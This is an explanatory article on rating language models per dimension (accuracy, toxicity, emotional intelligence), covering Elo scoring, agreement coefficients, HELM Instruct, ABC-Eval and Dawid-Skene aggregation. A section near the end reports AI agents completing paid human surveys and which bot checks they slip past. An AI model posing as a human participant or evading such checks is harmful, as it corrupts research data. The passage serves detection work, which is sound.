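# Rating AI models dimension by dimension: what crowds can and cannot measure about factual accuracy, toxicity and emotional intelligence

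## What is a per-dimension rating, and how does it differ from one overall score?

A per-dimension rating is a person's judgement of one quality of a language model's output, such as its factual accuracy, made separately from any judgement of its other qualities. Researchers collect these ratings from many people and give each model one score per quality. Most public rankings based on human votes are instead single-score leaderboards, where voters pick the better of two answers and their votes are combined into one overall score for each model.

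In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had GPT-4 write deliberately wrong answers to the question "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" One answer recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, the seminars of an invented Dr. Monty Farquhar, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Suppose a chatbot gave the same advice but opened with a kind remark about how hard the week must have been. If a voter preferred it to a curt but correct answer, the vote would record a win and no sign of the errors. A rater who scored three qualities separately would have a place to record them, and might give the answer 1 out of 5 for factual accuracy, 1 out of 5 for toxicity (the best mark, since nothing in it is offensive) and 4 out of 5 for emotional intelligence.

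Real voters do behave this way. Wu and Aji paid crowd raters, people with no special training in the subject, to compare twelve kinds of answers to 40 general questions. Answers of roughly 100 words with about three major factual errors scored 1025 on the Elo scale, a points system from chess, while correct answers half as long scored 970.

Here, factual accuracy means whether the claims in an output are true, toxicity means whether the text is hateful, abusive or harmful to its reader, and emotional intelligence means whether the output recognises feelings and responds well to them. These categories can overlap. Advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day is both false and harmful, so a rater who reads "harmful" broadly will mark it down for both accuracy and toxicity. Researchers may also draw the categories differently. Wu and Aji count logical consistency as part of accuracy, but others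 may not. The three qualities also differ in what could settle a dispute. Raters who disagree about accuracy can look up the claim, but whether a remark is abusive depends partly on who reads it. The best judge of a consoling reply is the person who needs consoling, and that person is seldom the rater.

### Scores and comparisons

A rater can judge a quality by absolute rating or by pairwise comparison. An absolute rating places one output on a scale. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues showed raters an instruction and a model's response, then asked five multiple-choice questions about the response's helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each option stood for a whole number from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs side by side and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie.

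The choice of format is independent of how many questions raters answer. Wu and Aji kept the pairwise format but asked for three verdicts on each pair, on accuracy, helpfulness and language, so every model got three Elo scores. GPT-4 also served as an AI judge, a language model that rates the outputs of language models. When it gave one overall verdict, long answers with several minor factual errors scored higher than short correct ones, 1206 to 1096. When it judged accuracy alone, the short correct answers scored higher, 1158 to 993. Asking separate questions did not significantly improve the crowd raters' verdicts.

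Absolute ratings show how well a model performs, not just how it ranks against others. An average of 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy means that raters found little to object to, whereas a model can come first in a pairwise accuracy ranking even when every competitor invents half its facts. But people find comparisons easier. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, collected both kinds of judgement on translated sentences. Annotators took an average of 26 seconds to score a sentence on two five-point scales and 20 seconds to rank it against rival translations, and they agreed more often on the ranks. The instructions didn't explain how many grammatical errors separate one point on the scale from the next, so many annotators made up rules of thumb or used the scale to rank the translations anyway. To address this, HELM Instruct gives raters a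 written rubric and graded examples.

Comparisons can fail to produce a winner when two outputs hardly differ on the quality being judged. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report ties in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, against 10% on the overall winner.

### What an Elo score contains

To turn thousands of comparisons into a score, one needs a model of how strength relates to winning. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Elo ratings put the same curve on a different scale. If a and b are the ratings of A and B, then:

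chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64. So A should win about 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. In Bradley-Terry terms, A is 1.78 times as strong as B.

The classic Elo procedure updates the ratings after every vote. Wu and Aji subtracted the expected result from the actual one (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), multiplied the difference by 32 and added it to the model's rating. A model rated 100 points above its opponent gains about 12 points if it wins, loses about 20 if it loses, and loses 4 or 5 if it ties. Because the order of the votes affects the final ratings, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the votes in random order.

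The formula has no term for any particular quality. A model that wins 64% of the time gets the same score whether it wins because its claims are more often true, because its answers are longer, or because it flatters people. The scores are also only relative. The formula uses just the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model on the leaderboard would not change any prediction. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors talk to two models and vote between them. When they wrote, in early 2024, a version of GPT-4 was rated 1162 there, and nobody could tell from that figure whether it hallucinated (stated falsehoods as fact) 1% of the time or 50%. An Elo score from votes on accuracy alone would at least identify the quality being compared, but it still wouldn't show how often a model hallucinates.

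### Agreement, and what it is worth

A score labelled "accuracy" lacks reliability if the raters disagree so much that another group would have produced a different score. Raters can also agree but all be judging something else, such as how confident the prose sounds. The score then lacks validity, which is how far a rating measures the quality it is named after. Reliability is much easier to check because it requires only the ratings themselves.

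The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. It flatters them whenever one label dominates: two people who mark everything "not toxic" agree perfectly without reading a word. Statisticians therefore correct for the agreement that chance would produce. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

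Chance agreement here is how often the two would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters mark the same 100 chatbot answers as toxic or not toxic and disagree about eight, with each rater marking four as toxic that the other does not. The table shows the results for one batch in which they find toxic answers common and another in which they find them rare.

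| | Toxic answers common | Toxic answers rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "toxic" | 46 | 1 |
| Both mark "not toxic" | 46 | 91 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the batch with few toxic answers, each rater marks five as toxic, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905. The raters beat chance by 0.015 out of a possible 0.095, which gives a kappa of 0.16. High raw agreement with a low kappa is called the kappa paradox, but the low kappa makes sense here. The raters agree that most chatbot answers are harmless but hardly agree on which ones are toxic, since they both flagged only one of the nine answers that either of them flagged.

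Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. These properties suit a crowd in which each person rates a few outputs on a five-point scale. As the table shows, skewed labels lower alpha just as they lower kappa.

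Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but uses a different chance term. With two labels, the term is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of outputs that the raters mark as toxic. This term shrinks as one label becomes more dominant, while kappa's chance term grows. In the skewed batch, AC1's chance term is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.91.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 as the standard choice. Their three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or communities, and nearly every trial had randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. The recommendation goes too far for toxicity, because toxic answers are the rare class and also what the raters are looking for. The same is true of seizures in newborn babies. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and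 Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), which is about detecting them, shows that under strong imbalance AC1 stays above 90% even when every case of the rare class is missed.

Kappa is exactly 0 whenever one rater gives every output the same label and the other departs from it at least once, however often the two match. This happens because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies public commentary on AI harms, reports a case of this. No single coefficient is enough for skewed labels, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives alpha, kappa and raw agreement together. Reports should also give the number of outputs each rater flagged, so that readers can recalculate the coefficients.

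Researchers often label kappa values using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. The labels do not apply to AC1, because the same number means something different on that measure.

Agreement, however it is calculated, is evidence only of reliability. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that high agreement can come from biased or oversimplified guidelines, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. The first problem probably appears in Wu and Aji's overall votes. The kappa between two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, was 0.51, compared with 0.08 between crowd raters and experts. But each AI judge chose the longer answer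 about two times in three, and a shared preference for length would produce agreement whether or not the longer answers were better.

### Where rating by dimension comes from

Per-dimension rating began in machine translation about sixty years ago. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) wanted a dependable way to grade human and machine translations of a Russian book on cybernetics. He had raters score intelligibility from 1 to 9 and fidelity to the original from 0 to 9. To judge fidelity, raters read the translation first and then the original, and scored how much the original added to or changed what they had understood. Raters who knew no Russian used a careful English version in place of the original, and they were more reliable than the raters who read Russian. Intelligibility and fidelity were highly correlated in Carroll's results, although in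 principle a translation can read well and still contradict its source.

Non-experts took over the job of rating machine translations in the 1990s, in evaluations for the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, describe how the first round, in 1992, relied on panels of professional translators. It was hard to get enough of them for a week or more, and harder to get them to agree. The organisers replaced the panels with narrower questions that any literate English speaker could answer. Raters judged adequacy by how much of the information in a professional translation also appeared in the machine's version, and fluency by whether each sentence read like good English. In January 1994, thirty people answered these questions and took a comprehension test in a single day, making an average of 769 judgements each.

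Crowd rating of chatbots by dimension developed from this arrangement, but raters lost an important aid, a correct answer to check against. The adequacy raters did not need to know French or Japanese, because they had a correct translation in front of them. Wu and Aji's crowd raters saw only a question and two answers.

By 2007 fluency and adequacy scales were the most common way for people to evaluate machine translation, but Callison-Burch and colleagues had come to distrust them. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.250 for fluency and 0.226 for adequacy, compared with 0.373 for ranking whole sentences. These figures are not standard Cohen's kappa, because the researchers set chance agreement at one in five for the scales and one in three for the rankings. People's fluency and adequacy scores were also so closely correlated that the researchers said the distinction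 "might be false". One possible cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities.

Research on dialogue systems and on automatic summarisation adopted the same approach, and Zhang and colleagues cite both as precedents for HELM Instruct. *SummEval* (2020) had crowd workers and experts read a news article and then rate summaries of it from 1 to 5 on relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. Consistency there means agreement with the article, so a summary that faithfully repeats the article's mistake should still get full marks for consistency. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), which evaluated summaries in several languages, tried all four criteria and found close to zero agreement between annotators. The annotators struggled to tell the criteria apart, and the study kept only coherence and consistency.

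## How are the ratings collected?

### Who rates, and whose prompts

Chatbot Arena lets any visitor to its site vote. This brings in many votes at little cost, but because the raters are self-selected, it is hard to say whose opinions the votes represent. Other researchers pay their raters. Some hire from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace for small online tasks. Others, including Petrova and colleagues, recruit a panel, often through Prolific, a company that finds participants for research studies. Hiring annotators who regularly label text and training them for the task costs more.

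The choice of raters can decide whether a study gets finished. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, planned to run the same chatbot evaluation with university students, Mechanical Turk workers and annotators from Surge HQ, a data-labelling company. In a trial, they gave each group two weeks to evaluate five conversations. Only the Surge annotators finished. Too few students took part, and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. The comparison was uneven, though, because the Surge annotators earned about $20 an hour and the others about $10.

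*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,200 respondents from ten recruitment platforms. Companies with their own panels supplied the best data, followed by hybrid networks and then marketplaces. The panels charged more but were the cheapest source of data of acceptable quality. The result benefits Prolific, which funded the study and employs its lead author, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

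Raters do not always write the prompts themselves. Chatbot Arena visitors rate answers to their own questions, while an outside rater has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Finch and colleagues had 46 undergraduates chat with four chatbots about anything they liked, for at least 30 turns, and then had Surge annotators rate the 400 conversations.

Those chatbots almost never produced offensive language. But the students were cooperative, and Finch and colleagues note that similar chatbots reliably turn offensive when people provoke them. A toxicity score therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, and friendly prompts can make every model look harmless.

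### A worked case: HELM Instruct

HELM Instruct, from February 2024, tested models that are long out of date, but its procedure shows how the choices fit together. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from seven existing collections, or "scenarios". These included developers' test questions for their own chatbots, the opening messages of recorded dialogues, and popular ChatGPT prompts on subjects such as health and marketing. From any collection with more than 100 prompts, they drew 100 at random. They gave the prompts to four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta), which produced at most 2,800 responses in total.

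Raters answered all five of HELM Instruct's questions about each response, and each possible score came with a written description. One group of human raters worked on Mechanical Turk and the other at Scale, a data-labelling company. GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 also rated every response, using the same questions and options but without the guidelines and graded examples that the human raters received.

Zhang and colleagues chose the Mechanical Turk raters from 19 workers who had done well in an earlier study. Each worker rated 17 test items that the researchers had already scored, and an answer counted as correct if it fell within one point of the researchers' score. The researchers kept the 16 workers who were correct more than 85% of the time. The test is lenient, because someone who always answers 4 is correct whenever the researchers chose 3, 4 or 5. Scale's workers rated the same 17 items,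 and then rated hidden test cases throughout the job.

Each platform supplied two ratings per response. On Mechanical Turk, each pair cost $0.76 plus fees, so the full set cost at most about $2,130. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a worker who rated one response a minute would earn $22.80 an hour. A minute is little time to read a response and judge five qualities, and it leaves no time to look anything up. The form also contained no source to check the response against. HELM Instruct has no separate criterion for factual accuracy, but a study that used its procedure to measure accuracy would mostly measure whether answers sound right.

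GPT-4 came first in 10 of the 20 combinations of criterion and evaluator. Claude 1.3 had the best averages for understandability and harmlessness, often by narrow margins. The models scored lowest on helpfulness and conciseness.

Zhang and colleagues then used Pearson correlation to check how closely the scores from the two groups of people and the two AI judges matched. The correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. Across all five criteria, correlations on individual responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which here was between about a quarter and a half.

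When the researchers averaged the scores within each scenario, GPT-4's correlation with the human raters rose from 0.66 to 0.85 on Mechanical Turk and from 0.56 to 0.90 at Scale. Averaging over many responses cancels out random errors in single ratings, but not errors that all the raters share. A crowd can therefore give a steady average even if any one rating is a poor guide.

The evaluators agreed least on conciseness and understandability. The AI judges gave most responses 5 out of 5 for understandability, which left little variation to correlate. They scored conciseness more harshly than people did. A constant gap between two raters' scores does not lower their correlation, so the AI judges and the people probably also disagreed about which responses were wordy.

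### Scales, comparisons and yes-or-no flags

Raters can mark whether each output contains a specific fault instead of scoring or comparing outputs. Finch and colleagues wrote 16 yes-or-no labels for single chatbot messages and called the method ABC-Eval. For accuracy, one label marks messages in which the chatbot invents or misstates encyclopedic or expert knowledge. For toxicity, another marks messages that are insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar. For emotional intelligence, a pair of labels records whether the chatbot responded well or badly to someone's emotions.

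A chatbot's score is the share of its messages that carry the label. Unlike an Elo score, it measures how often a fault occurs. Blender2, one of the four chatbots, misstated facts in less than 1% of its messages. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 15% of messages showed a lack of empathy or some other emotional misunderstanding.

Finch and colleagues compared four rating formats on the same conversations. Annotators flagged each message, scored each message from 1 to 5, scored each whole conversation from 1 to 5, and compared whole conversations in pairs. The researchers then counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed at the 5% significance level under each format, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 comparisons per pair.

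| Format | Median rating time, in minutes | Pairs told apart on facts | Pairs told apart on emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no flags on each message | 15.2 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 1 to 5 scale for each message | 19.9 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 1 to 5 scale for the conversation | 2.8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Pairwise comparison of conversations | 4.4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The times cover all the labels in a format, except that for flags they cover only the smaller set the researchers finally recommended. The table shows the flags for misstated facts and lack of empathy. The flag for good emotional responses separated only three pairs.

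The results for facts overstate the advantage of flags, because annotators used the scales and comparisons to judge how informative the chatbot was, and an invented fact can seem informative. The emotion labels are closer in meaning across the three methods, and flags did best there too. Annotators also agreed more on most flags than on most scales or comparisons, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 100 conversations that two people rated. The flag for offensive messages separated none of the six pairs, and its alpha had a very wide margin of error because so few messages were offensive.

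Some flags take far longer to collect than others. Finch and colleagues set their pay from completion times in a pilot. They paid $0.44 for checking one conversation for offensive messages, which at $20 an hour corresponds to about a minute and a quarter. They paid $1.15 for the empathy labels, or about three and a half minutes, and $1.96 for the factual labels, or nearly six. A budget that allows the same time for every dimension will leave too little for accuracy.

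A flag also doesn't measure degree, so a wrong publication date and a dangerous dose of medicine each count once. For an overall impression of a conversation, Finch and colleagues still recommend the quick 1 to 5 scale, with flags added for specific strengths and weaknesses.

They also tested which ratings predicted the overall quality scores the students gave their own conversations. Labels for emotional understanding predicted these scores well, but labels for factual knowledge predicted them poorly. At least in casual chats with these four chatbots, an overall score would have been a poor measure of accuracy.

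### One rater for everything, or one for each dimension

In HELM Instruct, one rater answered every question about a response. This saves time because the rater only has to read the response once. Finch and colleagues tried something similar in their first pilot, with 4 to 9 labels in each task. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was only 0.18, and annotators complained that they had too many labels to keep in mind. In the second pilot, each task had 1 to 4 related labels, and alpha rose to 0.49.

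Part of the rise came from a change of annotators, because most of the second group had graduate-level education. Among annotators with that level of education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. That comparison uses only four annotators in each round, who rated two conversations in the first round and six different ones in the second. It supports keeping tasks short, but it can't show how much shorter tasks would improve agreement.

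Raters' training also matters. Finch and colleagues listed borderline cases for each label, especially those that pilot annotators had got wrong, and wrote three practice conversations around them. After each conversation, annotators saw every disagreement between their answers and the researchers', with an explanation. The third conversation was an entrance test, in which annotators could make mistakes on at most one message for the offensive-language task and two for the factual and empathy tasks.

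This kind of training makes raters apply a definition consistently, which suits a label such as "misstates a fact". For toxicity or empathy, it carries the danger that James warns of. If the researchers have a narrow idea of what counts as insulting, training will teach it to every rater and they will agree more often, while people who would have objected may fail the entrance test.

Raters can also stop paying attention after they pass. Hidden test items, like those at Scale, catch some of this, but they need to include some clearly bad answers, or they will miss raters who mark everything "not toxic" without reading. Zhang and colleagues monitored their Mechanical Turk workers and sent them personal feedback.

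### More items or more raters?

A fixed budget can pay for one rating on each of 1,000 outputs or 20 ratings on each of 50. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Google researchers Korn and Welty argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that studies often need more than ten to capture how people disagree.

They base this on simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fitted statistical distributions to real datasets in which several people had labelled each item, then drew artificial ratings from those distributions. They also simulated two AI models labelling the same items, one deliberately worse than the other. They then tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings and looked for the smallest that revealed the difference between the models at the 5% significance level.

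The answer depends on how one scores the models. One measure, how often a model's label matches the majority vote, treats a comment that 51% of people find toxic the same as one that 99% find toxic. Another measure, total variation, compares the full spread of people's answers with that of the model's simulated answers. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and 90% of the model's simulated answers do, the total variation for that comment is 0.3. A lower value means a closer match.

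The table gives the smallest sufficient budget among those tried, along with the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: 107,620 social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 raters per item |
| DICES: 350 chatbot conversations, rated for safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 rater per item | 500 ratings, 80 raters per item |
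| D3code: 4,554 items, rated for offensiveness | 2,500 ratings, 2 raters per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 raters per item |

When the total number of ratings is fixed and each item is decided by majority vote, adding raters per item can make a comparison of models less reliable because fewer items get rated. In simulations with 2,500 ratings of the toxicity data, the better model scored higher in 86% of runs when each comment had one rater, but in only 41% when 25 comments had 100 raters each.

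The case for many raters is weaker than the table suggests. In the same runs, the better model won on spread of opinion 86% of the time with one rater per comment, about 77% with 5 to 25 raters, and 87% with 250. At 120 ratings per comment, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, which may be enough to separate two simulated models but can't represent the many kinds of abuse a chatbot might produce. Pandita and colleagues also could not afford to check their recommendations on newly collected data.

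In addition, the simulated models predict what people would say about a comment, whereas on a leaderboard people rate what the models wrote. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) is closer to a leaderboard. It compared rating a set of documents once with rating half as many documents twice, and the single ratings gave more stable results. It had only three ratings per item, so it could not test large groups of raters.

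For ranking models by average accuracy, most of the money should go to more prompts. For toxicity, where disagreement between groups of people may be what researchers want to measure, a smaller set of prompts with dozens of raters each makes sense. Either way, some items need at least two raters, because researchers can't calculate agreement from single ratings. Finch and colleagues therefore had a second person rate a quarter of their conversations.

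### Raters who use AI, and agents that replace them

Crowd raters can now ask a chatbot for the answer. If many do, the crowd's score effectively becomes an AI judge's score. It may also look more reliable, because raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. How much this harms the ratings depends on the dimension. A rater who uses a chatbot to find a source may judge accuracy better than one who guesses, but a rater who asks it whether a consoling message sounds kind is no longer giving the human reaction that the researchers paid for.

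The best evidence on how often crowd workers use AI to complete studies comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with records of the studies they had completed. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. That rate did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026. These workers' total AI use could be higher, since most also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect.

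About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which are what a rating study collects. Prolific's own detector screens only open-ended text. Workers also didn't risk much by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the study's instructions visibly banned AI.

AI use by participants can be far more common on other platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who copied questions out and pasted text in, or who admitted to using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure amounts to four participants, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. The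 survey's open-ended questions also encouraged more AI use than rating buttons would.

Some familiar checks no longer work. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds said they had seen AI-written ones, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a warning sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Language models also pass ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree".

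Open-ended checks worked better. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". A simple multiple-choice comprehension question also helped. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because people who used AI for the written answers clicked through the rest carelessly. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired, with nearly 30% of participants in that version giving one-word or irrelevant answers to open questions.

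AI agents can also complete a survey with no person involved. Gordon and colleagues detected them in at most 1% of responses on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where the figure was 11% to 16%, but the responses there looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. In a trial, Prolific's detection tool had identified all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that agents could get past survey checks, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

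Low cost could make agents more common. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents 40 times each through a survey that paid human participants £0.75. Three of the agents used freely downloadable models and, apart from the hardware, cost only the electricity to run them. Only one of the nine cost more to run than a participant earned.

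Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Cloudflare's bot detection caught none. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores visitors on how human they appear, flagged two commercial agents on every run and never flagged some others. Logging paste attempts caught two other commercial agents on every run. Hidden instructions that only a machine would read caught the free agents on every run, but only when the researchers hid the text in one particular way.

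The agents' written answers differed clearly from human ones, but their ratings on 0 to 10 scales did not. A study that collects only scores may therefore struggle to detect agents. A sensible precaution is to ask raters to explain some of their ratings in a sentence and to keep the explanations for inspection.

Another option is a video attention check. *Mission Possible* (2026), by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, tested one that 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed, according to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026).

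Asking respondents not to use AI may also stop some agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey. When the survey included this request, Gemini and Claude each refused in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30. An agent built to cheat would presumably ignore the request.

A leaderboard can also limit the effect of AI-assisted submissions by capping how much each person contributes. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 21 of the 408 workers produced 64% of these submissions. The researchers recommend tracking workers across studies, since a single set of ratings may contain too little evidence to identify who is using AI.

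## How are many raters' answers combined?

A crowd study produces thousands of separate judgements, many from people who never rated the same outputs, and aggregation turns these into scores. For pairwise comparisons, researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, sometimes adding terms for ties and weighting the raters to match a population. Absolute ratings and yes-or-no flags need other methods, which differ mainly in what they assume about raters who disagree.

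### The mean and the majority vote

The simplest score is the mean of a model's ratings, which Zhang and colleagues reported for HELM Instruct. A mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5 and gives every rater the same weight. It also relies on each model getting a similar mix of lenient and harsh raters.

Suppose two chatbots write equally good answers, and one rater gives them 4.5 on average while another gives them 3.5. If the lenient rater scores 70% of the first chatbot's answers and 30% of the second's, the chatbots will average 4.2 and 3.8. The gap disappears when each rater scores half of each chatbot's answers. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by having each rater score every model's answer to the same prompt.

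Some researchers use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. This protects the score from a careless rater, but it can also drop the rating of the one person who noticed that a date was wrong.

A majority vote usually decides labels such as "toxic". If three raters each pick the right label 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. But adding raters makes the result worse when each rater is right less than half the time. If each notices a veiled insult only 40% of the time, a majority of three catches it 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

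According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023), majority voting does badly when most of the workers are wrong or when some are much more accurate than others. Both conditions are likely with crowd raters. For example, most raters may believe a plausible falsehood, and majority voting gives the one rater who looks it up no more weight than the others.

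### Dawid-Skene: an error table for each rater

Researchers could give better raters more weight if they knew how often each rater made each kind of mistake. Normally they would learn this by comparing the raters' labels with correct ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these error rates without correct labels. They were working on patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true condition may never be known.

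Their model gives each rater a table showing how likely that rater is to choose each answer for each true label. The numbers below are invented. Ana is careful, Ben is mediocre, and Carl clicks without reading.

| Rater | Chance of flagging a toxic answer | Chance of flagging a harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 2% |
| Ben | 60% | 20% |
| Carl | 30% | 30% |

Suppose that 10% of all answers are toxic, and that Ana flags a particular answer while Ben and Carl do not. A majority vote would call it harmless. Under the model, one multiplies the share of toxic answers by the chance of each rater's response:

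toxic: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.0252

harmless: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0101

The probability that the answer is toxic is 0.0252 / (0.0252 + 0.0101), or 71%. If Ben and Carl had flagged it and Ana had not, the probability would be 3%. Carl's response makes no difference in either case, because it multiplies both lines by the same factor.

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that this amounts to a weighted vote. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Ana's flag adds ln(0.9/0.02), or 3.8, and Ben's adds ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.1. If Ana raises no flag, she contributes −2.3 instead. A majority vote is the special case in which everyone's vote has the same weight.

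In practice, researchers don't know the error tables in advance, so they estimate the tables and the true labels together by repeating two steps described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026).

1. Using the current error tables, calculate the probability that each answer is toxic, as above.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate the error tables and the overall share of toxic answers.

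For the second step, suppose three answers have toxic probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and Ana flagged the first two. The probabilities add up to 1.6 toxic answers, of which Ana caught 1.5, so her new detection rate is 94%. The remaining 1.4 answers count as harmless, and she flagged 0.5 of them, so her new false-alarm rate is 36%. The share of toxic answers becomes 1.6 out of 3. The researchers then repeat both steps with the new tables until the numbers stop changing. This procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

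The starting point matters because the ratings alone don't determine which group of answers is toxic. The model would fit equally well with "toxic" and "harmless" swapped throughout. Researchers commonly start from the majority view to decide which group is which, assuming that most raters do better than chance.

#### When everyone makes the same mistake

Dawid-Skene measures raters against one another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* calls this "a popularity contest for labels". If nine out of ten raters share the same misconceptions about health and the tenth checks each claim, the method will treat the popular view as the truth and count the checker's correct answers as errors when they contradict it. It will then give her less influence on other claims, including those where the other raters have no firm opinion. The resulting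 scores will look very reliable, but they will measure how well a chatbot agrees with the misconceptions. Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on X, tries to reduce this danger by looking for agreement among people who usually disagree.

Shared mistakes also make the method assign too high a probability to the labels it favors. The multiplication in the first step is correct only if raters make their errors independently, given the true label. A post on the forum for the statistical language Stan, *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, warns that this is usually false, because some items are harder than others and raters tend to make mistakes together. When ten raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on one of two equally likely labels, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1 if their errors are independent, but only 7 to 3 if they all copied their answer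 from the same chatbot.

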